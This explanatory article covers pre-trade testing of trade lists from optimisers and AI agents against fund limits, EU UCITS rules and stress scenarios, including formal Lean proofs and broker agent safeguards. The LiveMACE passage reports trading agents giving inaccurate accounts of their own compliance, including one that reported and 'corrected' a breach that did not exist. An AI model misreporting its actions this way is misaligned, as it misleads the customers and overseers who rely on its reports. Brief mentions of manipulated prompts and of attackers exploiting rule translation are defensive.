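# Testing AI-generated trade lists against limits and market scenarios before execution

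## How does a model's trade list become orders, and where is it tested?

A trade list is a set of proposed purchases and sales, with quantities, for one portfolio. Portfolio managers can write trade lists by hand, but software now produces them too. An optimiser searches for the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. A machine-learning model forecasts prices, and another program turns the forecasts into trades. During 2026, several retail brokers also opened their customers' accounts to agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a broker's order interface, and act in several steps.

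A computer can test any of these lists before orders go out. It calculates the holdings that would result if every trade went through, checks them against the portfolio's rules, and estimates how much they would lose in a market crisis. Testing first matters because trades are expensive to undo. A fund that buys the wrong shares on Monday can sell them on Tuesday, but it pays trading costs twice and has to take Tuesday's price.

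### An example fund

A hypothetical $100m fund holds $40m of broad equities, $10m of technology equities, $30m of US Treasuries, $15m of corporate bonds and $5m of cash. A holding's portfolio weight is its value divided by the portfolio's total value, so technology equities have a weight of 10%.

The manager works under a mandate, the written terms for running a client's money, including what the manager may buy and how much. A mandate might forbid borrowing, for example. Some of the terms are limits, which are numerical bounds on a holding, an exposure or a loss. This fund has four limits: technology at most 25%, all equities at most 65%, cash at least 2%, and a loss of at most 25% in any of the market crises used to test the fund. A portfolio or an order outside a limit is a breach, so 26% in technology would be a breach.

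A model now proposes to sell $15m of Treasuries and buy $15m of technology equities. Because the fund is worth $100m, each figure in millions is also a percentage of the fund.

| Holding | Now | Trade | After the trades | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad equities | $40m | none | $40m | none of its own |
| Technology equities | $10m | +$15m | $25m | at most 25% |
| All equities | $50m | +$15m | $65m | at most 65% |
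| Treasuries | $30m | −$15m | $15m | none |
| Corporate bonds | $15m | none | $15m | none |
| Cash | $5m | none | $5m | at least 2% |

The list meets all three limits on holdings and is exactly at two of them. The table isn't enough to check the fourth limit, because that depends on how far each kind of asset falls in a crisis.

### From the model to the market

Models often produce target weights, but a broker needs a number of shares. To convert one to the other, the fund multiplies the target weight by the value of the portfolio, subtracts the value of what it already holds, and divides by the share price. If it buys technology through a share that costs $250, the order is (25% × $100m − $10m) ÷ $250, or 60,000 shares. This calculation depends on an accurate record of holdings. If the fund bought $2m of technology with cash yesterday and the record does not yet include it, the formula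 still gives 60,000 shares, and technology ends at 27% of the portfolio instead of 25%.

Once the quantities are known, the manager's software can run a what-if test, which calculates how the proposed trades would change exposures, compliance with limits, and losses in a crisis. The crisis is defined by a scenario, a specified set of market moves such as equities down 40% and Treasuries up 15%. A firm's scenario set is all the scenarios it routinely applies to a portfolio, and the stress loss is the loss in any one of them as a share of the portfolio's value.

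A scenario has no probability attached to it, but two other common measures are based on probability. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. Expected shortfall, also known as CVaR, is the average loss in the cases where the loss exceeds VaR. If a portfolio lost between $2m and $6m on each of its ten worst days out of 1,000 trading days, and $3m on average across those ten, its one-day VaR at the 99% level is about $2m and its expected shortfall is about $3m. The VaR would be the same if the portfolio had lost $60m on its worst day instead of $6m.

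The results feed into the pre-trade checks, automatic tests that a trade must pass before it goes to the market. A firm can make a check a hard block, which stops the order and which the trader cannot override. If the 25% limit is a hard block, it stops a purchase that would take technology to 26%. A firm can also make a check a soft block, a warning that the trader may override. A soft block suits orders that exceed a tenth of the share's usual daily volume, because a trader may have a good reason for the size.

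A portfolio manager or, in a retail account, the customer then approves the trades, though some firms skip this step for routine trades. Approved trades enter an order management system, which records each one as a parent order and tracks it. A purchase of 60,000 shares sent all at once could push the price up, so an execution program splits it into smaller child orders. One standard method, TWAP (time-weighted average price), spreads equal child orders over the day, such as 120 orders of 500 shares. Another, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), makes the child orders larger during the hours when the stock usually trades most.

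Splitting can make a fund breach a limit during the day, which a test of the final portfolio does not detect. The example fund pays for its technology shares by selling Treasuries, and the two orders may fill at different speeds. The fund has $5m of cash and must keep $2m, so it breaches the cash limit if purchases run more than $3m ahead of sales, even though its starting and final portfolios both comply. The execution program has to sell first or buy and sell at the same pace.

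The broker then runs its own checks, partly because regulators require them. NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk* describes the sequence for orders from agents, in a service that was still in beta and trading simulated money in July 2026. The server first confirms that the account may trade the product, checking, for example, that no temporary lockout applies and that the customer has accepted the required risk disclosures. The order then goes to the risk engine, the same program that evaluates orders a customer enters by hand. The engine compares the order with the account's free margin (the money available as a deposit against losses) and with maximum order and position sizes. An order that fails never reaches the market, and the agent receives the reason. If the agent's owner trades in the same account, both draw on the same margin and position limits.

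The agent can also ask for a dry run, which applies the same checks without creating an order and returns the projected margin, the remaining funds and the fees. A broker's check of this kind would establish that the example fund can pay for $15m of technology shares. It would not compare technology's weight with the 25% limit unless someone had entered an equivalent position limit, and it would not test the portfolio against any market scenario. The manager therefore has to test the mandate limits and the stress loss before the orders reach the broker.

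NinjaTrader's server stops tracking an order after 15 seconds and reports a failure, even though the order may still be live. An agent that tried again could buy twice, and the documentation tells users to check the portfolio before retrying.

After execution, monitoring software recalculates the weights as prices move. The example fund needs this immediately, because a 1% rise in technology shares, with nothing else changing, would put it over its limit without any further trades. Technology would then be worth $25.25m in a fund of $100.25m, a weight of about 25.2%.

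### What the source of the list changes

An optimiser can have the limits built in. In the usual form it looks for the weights that maximise expected return minus a penalty for risk, subject to a set of inequalities. For the example fund, three of these would be

technology ≤ 0.25; broad equities + technology ≤ 0.65; cash ≥ 0.02.

The optimiser can also include the stress-loss limit. For a portfolio of plain shares and bonds, the loss in a scenario is a weighted sum of the losses on each holding, so every scenario adds one more inequality. The solver then either returns weights that satisfy all the inequalities, up to a small numerical tolerance, or reports that no such weights exist. When the forecasts strongly favour one asset, the solution tends to be exactly at a limit, as in the example list. Later checks should therefore seldom find a breach of a limit the optimiser was given. They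 are meant to catch problems caused by information it lacked, such as a purchase missing from the record, a price that has since moved, or a clause of the mandate that nobody turned into an inequality.

A prediction model forecasts returns without representing a portfolio, so it can't apply portfolio limits. It might forecast that technology will return 3% next month and Treasuries 0.5%. A separate sizing rule turns this forecast into a trade, such as moving $15m from Treasuries to technology, and it applies limits only if the people who wrote it included them. When the resulting trade list breaches a limit, the sizing rule is the place to look, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

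*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, contrasts models that only predict prices or returns with language-model agents, which repeatedly take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision, place trades and learn from the outcome. The customer can state the goal in ordinary language. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the example of an instruction to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one share and 80% in another.

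Limits can also go into the prompt as a sentence, such as "never hold more than 25% in technology". But the model can still generate a list that would put 30% there. It may get the arithmetic wrong, work from old holdings, or be influenced by text someone else wrote. Robinhood warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on incomplete or outdated information. An instruction in the prompt may well make breaches rarer, but it can't guarantee that any particular list stays within the limit, so a separate program has to check.

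An agent has an advantage over a model that only forecasts because it can use the tests itself. It can request a dry run, receive the reason for a refusal and resize the order. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* suggests that customers ask their AI how a 10% fall in the dollar would affect their largest foreign holdings. This is a scenario in plain words, but the answer only informs the customer and does not stop an order.

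Published research covers the last stages of the pipeline in less detail than the first. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies of systems that produced tradable actions and had been tested in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs, and 47 reported how their orders would execute. Without those details, a good result is weak evidence about what happens when a trade list is turned into orders and sent to the market.

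### How far agents trade in late 2026

Retail brokers have gone furthest in linking models to real accounts. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts between January and June. Most used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets a broker build one interface to its trading tools for many different models. By November, seven of the 14 US brokers that Inskip (2026) tests in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* had their own MCP interfaces.

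These brokers enforce very different rules. According to Inskip, TradeStation holds every order until the customer approves it. Webull does the same on its hosted service, but customers who run its software on their own computers can let the agent trade directly, with default caps of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order. Public lets customers approve a strategy once and leave the agent to run it, but they can't set a cap. tastytrade requires a dry run of the exact order within the previous 60 seconds, which an unattended agent can do itself.

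In June, Interactive Brokers required customers to review and submit every order that an AI drafted, and this remains the default. But on 21 October, Inskip reports, it launched a service in which an agent submits orders without approval of each one. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) described the same change. The agent trades only shares and equity options, in a separate partition that the customer funds with cash, and it cannot borrow or sell short. To qualify, customers must first approve at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks. Access may still be patchy, because at the end of November Interactive Brokers' own page described the service as "planned" for eligible clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies.

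The number of users is small but growing fast. The Information reported that Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, against 27.7 million customers, and found that people were mostly experimenting, with some using the agent more for research than for trading. Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened an agent account by 29 September, about half a per cent of that customer base. It also said that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account, a count that includes price and balance lookups as well as trades.

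Professional traders are more reserved. Those interviewed in November for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported the same month that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production. So institutions use the technology, but mostly don't let it trade. According to the CFA Institute, Man Group's AlphaGPT generates trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data, which puts it at the very start of the pipeline. *Your Bourse Opens Trade Server to AI Prompts* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that when the vendor let brokers' staff start hedges through an AI assistant in August, it kept human confirmation for any action that affects positions or funds.

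No-touch trading, in which no human handles the order, predates AI agents, and institutions accept it where the stakes are low. Aberdeen Investments has used it since 2023, mainly for index-tracking portfolios and low-value trades, according to The DESK's *Traders see AI everywhere, all at once* (2026). Bond traders on a panel covered in *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026) wanted obligations to clients to govern how far automation goes. Not every senior manager expects the present caution to last. One markets head in Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise.

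## How are limits and mandates turned into checks that a program can run?

A limit such as "technology at most 25%" becomes a check once someone decides which holdings to add up and what to divide the total by. For each trade list, the program then calculates

weight after the trades = (current holdings + unfilled orders + proposed trades) ÷ value of the fund

and compares the result with the limit. With no unfilled orders, technology in the example fund comes to ($10m + $0 + $15m) ÷ $100m, which is exactly its 25% limit. With nothing to spare, small choices about what to count can decide whether the list passes.

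### Working out the portfolio after the trades

An unfilled order has gone to the market but has not yet traded. If this morning's order to buy another $1m of technology is still unfilled, the new list would take the fund's technology share to 26%, and a program that counted only holdings would miss the breach.

Unfilled sales may never go through, so a cautious program counts unfilled purchases towards a maximum but ignores unfilled sales. For a minimum on cash, it subtracts the cost of every purchase and adds nothing for sales. The example list fails the cash test, because paying $15m for technology out of $5m of cash leaves the fund $10m short. For the list to pass, the firm has to link the sale of Treasuries to the purchase so that the program counts both, and then control the timing of the two trades during execution.

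A trade list can also breach a limit temporarily when its trades settle on different days. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2024), gives the example of a fund that sells one security and buys another on the same day, each worth 5% of its assets. The cash from the sale arrives after one day, and the payment for the purchase leaves after two. In between, the fund's deposits at its bank exceed the legal maximum of 20%. The CSSF holds the fund responsible because the mismatch was predictable, and it expects pre-trade checks to take settlement dates into account. The program therefore needs a projected cash balance for each day as well as the final portfolio.

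Next, the program values everything at current prices. The example list contains 60,000 technology shares at $250. If the price is $250.50 when the check runs, the shares cost $15.03m, technology reaches 25.03% and the list fails, even if no other price has changed.

The program also needs a sector, country and issuer for each holding, usually from a data vendor's file. In 2018 S&P and MSCI, which maintain a widely used industry classification, moved Google's parent, Alphabet, from technology to communication services. A fund with 4% in Alphabet and 23% in other technology companies would have gone from breaching a 25% technology limit to complying with it, without trading.

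The value of the fund can also mean several things. The legal limits for UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for retail investors, use net asset value, which is assets minus debts. When a UCITS sets further limits, the CSSF requires the fund's documents to state which measure those limits use. Other types of fund may use capital or gross assets. Suppose a fund has $100m of net assets and $20m of debt, and holds $26m of technology investments. Technology is 26% of its net assets but 21.7% of its gross assets of $120m.

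### The main kinds of limit

Most limits can be checked with a sum, a division and a comparison. They differ in the data they need and in what someone has to decide before a programmer can code them.

| Limit | What the program calculates | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | All securities from one issuer ÷ fund value | Whether a subsidiary and its parent count as one issuer |
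| Sector | Holdings in the sector ÷ fund value | Whose classification to use |
| Country | Holdings from the country ÷ fund value | Whether a company belongs where it has its registered office, its stock listing or its sales |
| Rating | Bonds below a stated credit rating ÷ fund value | Which rating counts when agencies disagree, and how to treat unrated bonds |
| Leverage | Total exposure ÷ fund value | How to convert derivatives into exposure |
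| Liquidity | Days needed to sell a holding | How much the fund can sell per day without moving the price |
| Restricted list | Whether the issuer is on a list of forbidden names | Whether the ban covers the company's bonds and options as well as its shares |

A liquidity limit can set the maximum number of days a fund would need to sell a holding. Suppose a fund holds 300,000 shares of a small company, and investors trade 500,000 of the company's shares a day. If the fund limits its sales to a tenth of that volume, it can sell 50,000 shares a day and needs six days to sell them all. A five-day limit would allow it to hold at most 250,000 shares.

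A restricted list names what the fund may not buy. Xia and colleagues also describe a whitelist of permitted instruments. The whitelist is safer for an agent that can search the whole market for purchases, because it blocks a newly issued security until someone approves it. A restricted list lets the security through until someone adds it.

### A legal limit worked through: 5/10/40

EU law requires UCITS funds to spread their money across issuers. Under *Article 52* in the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) rulebook, a fund may invest at most 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. A member state may raise this limit to 10%, but then the holdings above 5% may not together exceed 40% of the fund's assets. This is usually called the 5/10/40 rule.

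To apply the rule, the program adds up the fund's securities by issuer and rejects any total above 10% of the fund's assets. It then adds together the issuers above 5% and rejects a sum above 40%. The CSSF gives an example in which a fund puts 9% of its assets into company A when it already holds 8% each in B and C and 9% each in D and E. Every holding is below 10%, but the five add up to 43%, so the purchase breaches the 40% limit.

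The fund can correct this without selling A by cutting B from 8% to 5%. B then no longer counts towards the 40%, so the sum falls to 35% although the fund has sold only 3% of its assets. Selling one percentage point each of B, C and D would also total 3%, but the sum would fall only to exactly 40%.

The same jump can put a buyer over the limit. A fund with four holdings of 9% and one of exactly 5% has a sum of 36%, because the 5% holding isn't counted. If the fund buys enough to raise that holding to 5.1%, the sum becomes 41.1%.

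This makes the rule awkward for an optimiser. The example fund's limits are plain sums of weights, but here the size of a holding determines whether it counts. One solution is to give each issuer a variable z that is either 0 or 1. With w for the issuer's weight and u for the amount that counts towards the 40%, the constraints are

w ≤ 0.05 + 0.05z; u ≥ w − 0.05(1 − z); u ≥ 0; and the sum of all the u's ≤ 0.40.

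If z is 0, the holding can't exceed 5% and u can be zero. If z is 1, the holding may go up to 10% and all of it counts. The solver now has to search combinations of zeros and ones, which can take much longer than solving a problem with only plain sums.

The article also has rules that the short name leaves out. Companies that share consolidated accounts count as one issuer, so if A and D belonged to the same group, the fund would have 18% in a single issuer. Member states may allow up to 20% in one group. They may also allow up to 35% in one government's bonds and 25% in one bank's covered bonds, which are bonds backed by assets such as mortgages. Neither kind of bond counts towards the 40% limit.

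Another clause caps a fund's combined exposure to one institution at 20% of its assets. A fund with 8% of its assets in a bank's shares, 11% on deposit there and 3% at risk in privately negotiated derivatives with the bank is within each separate limit. But the three add up to 22%, so a program that checks only the separate limits would miss the breach.

The limits also depend on the type of fund. *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets member states raise the issuer limit to 20% for funds that replicate an index, and ESMA (2023) confirmed that the 40% limit does not apply to these funds. The European Commission has proposed extending the 20% limit to funds managed by reference to an index, according to William Fry's *EC Markets Integration and Supervision Key Proposals for Investment Funds*. Whoever maintains the program has to follow such changes.

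The example fund's mandate has no issuer limit. If the 60,000 technology shares are all in one company, the list puts 15% of the fund into that company and still passes every check. The same purchase by a UCITS would breach its 10% issuer limit.

### Derivatives and funds inside funds

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on another asset, and it can expose a fund to far more risk than its market value suggests. Suppose that instead of buying technology shares, the example fund signs a total return swap with a bank. The bank pays the fund any gain on $15m of technology shares, and the fund pays the bank interest and any loss. The contract is worth roughly nothing on the first day, so technology stays at 10% of the fund by market value, but the fund gains and loses as if it held 25%.

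CESR (2010), the committee of European regulators that preceded ESMA, set out how to convert derivatives into equivalent positions in the underlying assets when calculating a UCITS's total exposure. Under this method, the swap would count as $15m. For a future on a share or an index, the exposure is the number of contracts multiplied by the contract size and the price of the underlying asset.

For an option, the program also multiplies by delta, which is how much the option's price moves when the underlying price moves by one unit. CESR's example is 100 put options on a European share index at 3,000 points, with ten units per contract and a delta of 0.5. The exposure is 100 × 10 × 3,000 × 0.5, or €1.5m. Delta changes as the market moves, so the exposure can move towards a limit without any trading.

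Put options gain value when shares fall, so a fund may buy them as insurance. But in CESR's calculation, every derivative adds to exposure unless it belongs to a recognised netting or hedging arrangement. A program without a record of those arrangements would count the puts as extra leverage.

The limit on exposure to a single counterparty uses a different number for the same contract. Better Regulation's *Article 43 Counterparty risk and issuer concentration* (2010), which reproduces an EU rule, counts privately negotiated derivatives at their market value when that value is positive. If technology shares rise by 4%, the bank owes the fund $0.6m under the swap. The program must then count the swap as $0.6m toward the counterparty limit and $15.6m toward the technology limit.

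A similar question is whether to count technology companies held through other funds. Suppose the example fund's $40m of broad equities is an index fund with a quarter of its money in technology companies. The example fund then indirectly owns another $10m of technology, and counting it would raise the proposed technology weight from 25% to 35%. The weight stays at 25% because the index fund counts as broad equity under the mandate. Without that rule, "technology at most 25%" could be read either way.

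European regulators have tended to favour looking through a fund to its underlying assets. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes technical advice on eligible assets for UCITS* (2025), ESMA recommended doing so for at least 90% of a UCITS's portfolio when judging which assets the fund may hold. A draft notice for Irish funds, summarised by William Fry, required issuer limits to include derivatives held inside the funds that a UCITS owns. To apply such rules, the program needs an up-to-date list of those funds' holdings.

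### When prices cause the breach

The 1% rise in technology shares brings the example fund to about 25.2% in technology and about 65.1% in equities overall. This puts the fund outside two limits, even though every trade it made was within them.

The CSSF calls a breach passive if it happens for reasons beyond the fund's control, mainly price movements. All other breaches are active, including those caused by human mistakes or computer failures and those that the fund could have foreseen or avoided but did nothing about. For example, if a bond matures and pushes the fund's bank deposits above 20%, the breach is active because the fund knew the maturity date in advance.

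Under the Luxembourg rules, a UCITS must correct an active breach as soon as it finds it and must receive compensation for any loss, however small the breach. Suppose a fund bought $16m of technology instead of $15m, taking its technology holding to 26%, and sold the extra $1m after a 3% fall. It would be entitled to $30,000 plus trading costs. If the price had risen, the fund would have kept the profit.

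The fund has a reasonable time to correct a passive breach and should consider its investors' interests. *Obligations Concerning the Investment Policies of UCITS*, a chapter of the EU directive, requires the fund to prioritize correcting the breach when it sells assets. The program should therefore save the holdings and prices each order was based on, so staff can later work out which kind of breach occurred.

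The distinction also affects how a programmer writes the check. After the 1% rise, the fund has to sell $187,500 of technology to get back to 25%. If it sells $100,000 first, technology is still slightly above the limit, so a check that rejects every portfolio above 25% would reject that sale. A better check rejects a list only if the trades would take the fund outside a limit or further outside one it already exceeds.

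A fund that buys right up to its limit can expect to breach it often, and the CSSF's emphasis on foreseeable breaches leaves room to argue about whether these are really beyond its control. It can avoid most of them by leaving some space. If the limit is L and the fund wants to withstand a rise of r in technology while everything else stays the same, its starting weight can be at most

L ÷ (1 + r(1 − L)).

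For a 25% limit and a 10% rise, this is about 23.2%. The example fund would buy $13.2m of technology instead of $15m.

How often the program must repeat the check depends on how the fund trades. The CSSF wants one check before each investment decision and another after the trade, no later than the fund's next net asset value calculation. Funds must comply at all times, but for diversification limits the CSSF generally accepts a check at each net asset value calculation. It expects more from funds that trade heavily between calculations, which would probably include a fund whose agent trades throughout the day.

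### Who writes the rules?

Language models make mistakes when calculating whether a trade will break a limit. *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of trading agents in changing markets, describes two models that repeatedly broke a 15% ceiling. When estimating the portfolio after a trade, they failed to combine their existing holdings, the new order and price movements. They also treated 15% as a target and left no margin below it.

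Another agent in the evaluation reported that its holdings of two cryptocurrencies, ether and solana, were above 15% and sold some of each to correct this, but the portfolio contained no such breach. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed all the rules in one round without citing any of them in thirty turns. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence of either compliance or a breach.

*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) uses exact, hand-written rules to check AI investment advice. Most of the recommendations that failed did so because of calculation errors rather than poor judgement. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic reliably, but someone has to translate the mandate into rules first.

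If a mandate sets a fixed range for each asset class, a program can check it from the holdings alone, as *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) notes. The portfolio either complies or doesn't each day, and good returns do not make up for a breach. But the ranges may change with market conditions. If a mandate lowers the maximum for equities "in stressed markets", the holdings are not enough, and someone has to define stress, perhaps as a set level of volatility for a set number of days.

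In *OpenPM* (2026), a system for evaluating AI portfolio managers, a language model converts a customer's plain-language description of what they want, such as "a cautious retiree", into limits in a fixed format and reports its confidence. The software then enforces those limits without calling the model again to interpret the description.

If confidence is low or the customer's description contradicts itself, *OpenPM* flags the problem and applies its "balanced" setting, which allows up to 10% in one company. The "conservative" setting allows 5%, so a cautious customer whose description was unclear could end up with twice as much in one company as that setting permits. For real money, it would be safer to apply the strictest setting or ask the customer.

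Xia and colleagues object that using a language model to translate a mandate into code adds a non-deterministic step to a layer that is supposed to be deterministic. The model can produce different code from the same text. If it translated the mandate again for every trade list, the same list could pass one day and fail the next. *OpenPM* avoids this by translating the mandate once and keeping the result, but every check then repeats any mistake in that translation.

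Their recommendation is to validate the translation against a deterministic set of tests and not to rely on the model's own answers. In practice, someone who understands the mandate would write down portfolios with known correct results. For the example fund's technology limit, these might include:

| Test case | Correct result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Technology at exactly 25% | Pass | "Less than 25%" instead of "at most 25%" |
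| Technology at 22%, an unfilled purchase of 2% and a list that buys 2% more | Fail | Leaving out unfilled orders |
| Technology shares at 20% and technology futures with an exposure of 6% | Fail | Counting futures at market value |
| Technology at 25.2% after a price rise and a list that sells a little of it | Pass | Blocking sales that reduce a breach |

The tests take some effort because people have to settle the ambiguities in the mandate before they can fill in the middle column, but they would have to do that anyway to write the rules by hand. The language model can help by drafting the code for hundreds of clauses, which leaves the staff more time for those with unclear wording.

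### Can a mathematical proof guarantee compliance?

In April 2026, *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposed a more ambitious approach, the Lean-Agent Protocol. It uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each proof is correct. An agent's order would reach the market only if the kernel accepted a proof that the order satisfies the firm's rules.

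The firm sets up the rules in advance:

1. Compliance officers write them in English. Rashie's example is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital."
2. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the text into Lean.
3. Lean compiles the result. If it reports an error, Aristotle revises the code and tries again. The firm then stores the finished rules where nobody can alter them.

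The rest happens each time the agent wants to trade:

1. The agent proposes an order, such as 50,000 Apple shares at the market price.
2. A program intercepts the order and collects the figures it needs, such as the available capital.
3. It turns the order into a statement that the trade satisfies all the rules.
4. If the kernel verifies a proof of the statement, the order goes ahead. Otherwise the system blocks it and records the reason.

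For the example fund, a hand-written version of the technology limit could look like this, with amounts in millions of dollars:

```
abbrev TechnologyOK (technology fund : Nat) : Prop :=
  4 * technology ≤ fund

example : TechnologyOK 25 100 := by decide
```

The first two lines define the rule that technology can be at most 25% of the fund, written as four times the technology holding being at most the fund's value. The last line states that $25m of technology in a $100m fund satisfies the rule, and Lean proves it by calculating that 100 ≤ 100. With $26m, Lean would have to prove that 104 ≤ 100, so no proof would exist and the system would block the order.

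Rashie argues that this gives mathematical certainty of compliance, but the certainty covers only the formal rule. If the translation had limited what the fund buys instead of what it holds, the rule would have been `4 * purchase ≤ fund`. Lean would accept this rule because it is mathematically sound. A $20m purchase would then pass with a valid proof, since 4 × 20 = 80 ≤ 100, even though it would take technology to 30% of the fund.

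The English example has a similar problem. It could mean that no single trade may exceed 10% of the day's capital, or that the day's trades together may not. If the limit applies to each trade and the capital figure is fixed in the morning, an agent can spend all the capital in ten trades, each with its own proof that it meets the limit.

*Type-Checked Compliance* has a section on translation error rates, but it reports no rate. Rashie argues there that Lean rejects flawed reasoning and Aristotle repairs it, so the output is correct relative to the formalised statement. That is a strong guarantee in mathematics, where Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. People can compare a competition problem with its formal version, and most of the difficulty is in the proof. Formalising a trading limit correctly is harder than proving that a trade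 complies with it, which may only require showing that 100 ≤ 100.

Rashie warns that rewording a policy can lead the model to use different symbols for the same concept, and that an attacker could exploit this to get a forbidden action approved. The paper proposes fixing a table of concepts and symbols before translation starts. It also proposes a trial phase in which the system only observes, while the firm measures the system's error rate by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. Anyone considering the system would want to see the trial results first.

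Rashie also proposes running the checker and the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps bad code away from the rest of the computer. This does little to stop a wrongly approved order, because approved orders are meant to leave the sandbox and go to the market. A proof also can't correct its inputs. If the record of holdings is out of date, Lean can prove only that the outdated figure is within the limit.

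The claimed speed of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for controlling access to computer systems, not from trading. Rashie suggests that the slow work of finding proofs is done in advance, but each order contains new numbers and needs a new proof. This hardly matters for simple comparisons, which Lean can calculate almost instantly. For complicated rules, the system might fail to find a proof in time and block an order that complies.

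Rashie compares the protocol with two existing products, one that uses language models to interpret requests and one that mainly checks whether data has the right format. Both are poor at enforcing portfolio limits. The more relevant comparison is with an ordinary rule program like the one in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, which always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. Lean adds almost nothing to such a program when the check is a simple comparison, such as whether 25 is at most 25.

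Formal proof is more useful for checking the program itself. Amazon used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever order the system reads them in. A fund manager could similarly prove that its 5/10/40 code never accepts a portfolio with more than 10% in one ordinary issuer. Such a proof would cover every possible portfolio, not just the ones someone thought to test.

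## How is the loss in a scenario calculated for the proposed portfolio?

The example list, which moves $15m from Treasuries into technology, meets the fund's three limits on holdings. The fourth limit allows a loss of at most 25% in any scenario. To check it, a program needs the portfolio after the trades and the return of each holding in each scenario:

stress loss = −(sum of each holding × its return in the scenario) ÷ value of the fund.

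The minus sign turns negative returns into a positive loss. Two invented scenarios illustrate the formula. Scenario A resembles 2008, when shares collapsed and investors moved into Treasuries for safety. Scenario B resembles 2022, when rising interest rates pushed down the prices of both shares and bonds.

| Holding | After the trades | Return in A | Loss in A | Return in B | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
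| Broad equities | $40m | −40% | $16.00m | −20% | $8.00m |
| Technology equities | $25m | −45% | $11.25m | −33% | $8.25m |
| Treasuries | $15m | +15% | −$2.25m | −30% | $4.50m |
| Corporate bonds | $15m | −10% | $1.50m | −15% | $2.25m |
| Cash | $5m | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| **Total after the trades** | $100m | | **$26.50m** | | **$23.00m** |
| **Total without the trades** | $100m | | **$17.50m** | | **$22.55m** |

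The list raises the loss in scenario A from 17.5% to 26.5%. That breaches the 25% limit, although every holding is within its own limit. In scenario B, the loss rises only from 22.55% to 23%.

The two results differ mainly because Treasuries, which the fund sells, gain 15% in A but lose 30% in B. In A, that gain offsets part of the fall in shares. Moving a dollar from Treasuries to technology replaces a gain of $0.15 with a loss of $0.45, which adds $0.60 to the portfolio's loss. Moving $15m therefore adds $9m. In B, the same move replaces a loss of $0.30 with one of $0.33, which adds only $0.03 per dollar. In general, the extra loss per dollar is the return of the asset sold minus the return of the asset bought.

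Without the trades, B is the fund's worst scenario. A program that rechecked only B to save time would find a loss of 23% and pass the list, so the program has to recalculate the loss in every scenario.

A limit on the worst loss also makes it harder to tell which position is causing the loss. Sui (2026) gives an example in *Exact Trade-Level Attribution of FRTB-IMA Capital*, a paper on bank capital rules. There are two trades and two scenarios, and each trade loses $1m in a different scenario and nothing in the other. The worst loss is $1m, and it is still $1m after removing either trade. A what-if test that removed trades one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

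### Why one more test costs almost nothing

The returns in A and B don't depend on how much the fund holds. A firm can therefore calculate them once, before any list arrives, and store them in a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each instrument. If R is this table and w is the list of holdings in dollars, a single matrix multiplication gives the losses in all the scenarios:

losses = −R × w.

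With a table of 1,000 scenarios and 5,000 instruments, calculating the losses takes five million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few milliseconds. If the program has stored the current portfolio's losses, it needs only the columns for the instruments being traded, so a list of 20 trades takes 20,000 multiplications. An optimiser or an agent can therefore try thousands of lists before choosing one.

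The table can also include options. An option's value doesn't move in proportion to the share price, but two identical options lose exactly twice as much as one, which is all the multiplication requires. For swaps and futures, the table has to hold a loss in dollars per contract, because they may be worth nothing at the start and a percentage return would be meaningless.

The table goes out of date because an option's entry depends on the current share price and the time left until the option expires. The firm therefore has to recalculate the entry at least daily and after any large price move. If a trade list contains an instrument that has no column yet, the program should stop, because treating the missing entry as zero would make a newly issued share look as safe as cash.

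### From market moves to the return on each security

Filling in the table is the hardest part because a scenario usually specifies moves in only a few markets, while a fund may own 2,000 securities. A factor model connects the two by estimating how much each security moves when a market-wide factor, such as the stock market or interest rates, moves by 1%.

The simplest factor model has one factor, the stock market, and a share's sensitivity to it is called beta. In Scenario A, technology shares fall 45% when broad equities fall 40%, so their beta is 1.125. In Scenario B, broad equities fall 20%, so the same beta predicts a 22.5% fall in technology shares, but the scenario specifies 33% because rising interest rates also hurt them. On $25m of technology shares, the model would understate the loss by about $2.6m.

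Adding Treasuries as a second factor fixes this:

technology return = 1.23 × broad equity return + 0.28 × Treasury return.

This gives exactly −45% in A and −33% in B. But two coefficients can be chosen to fit almost any two scenarios, so the match is weak evidence of how well the formula would work in a third.

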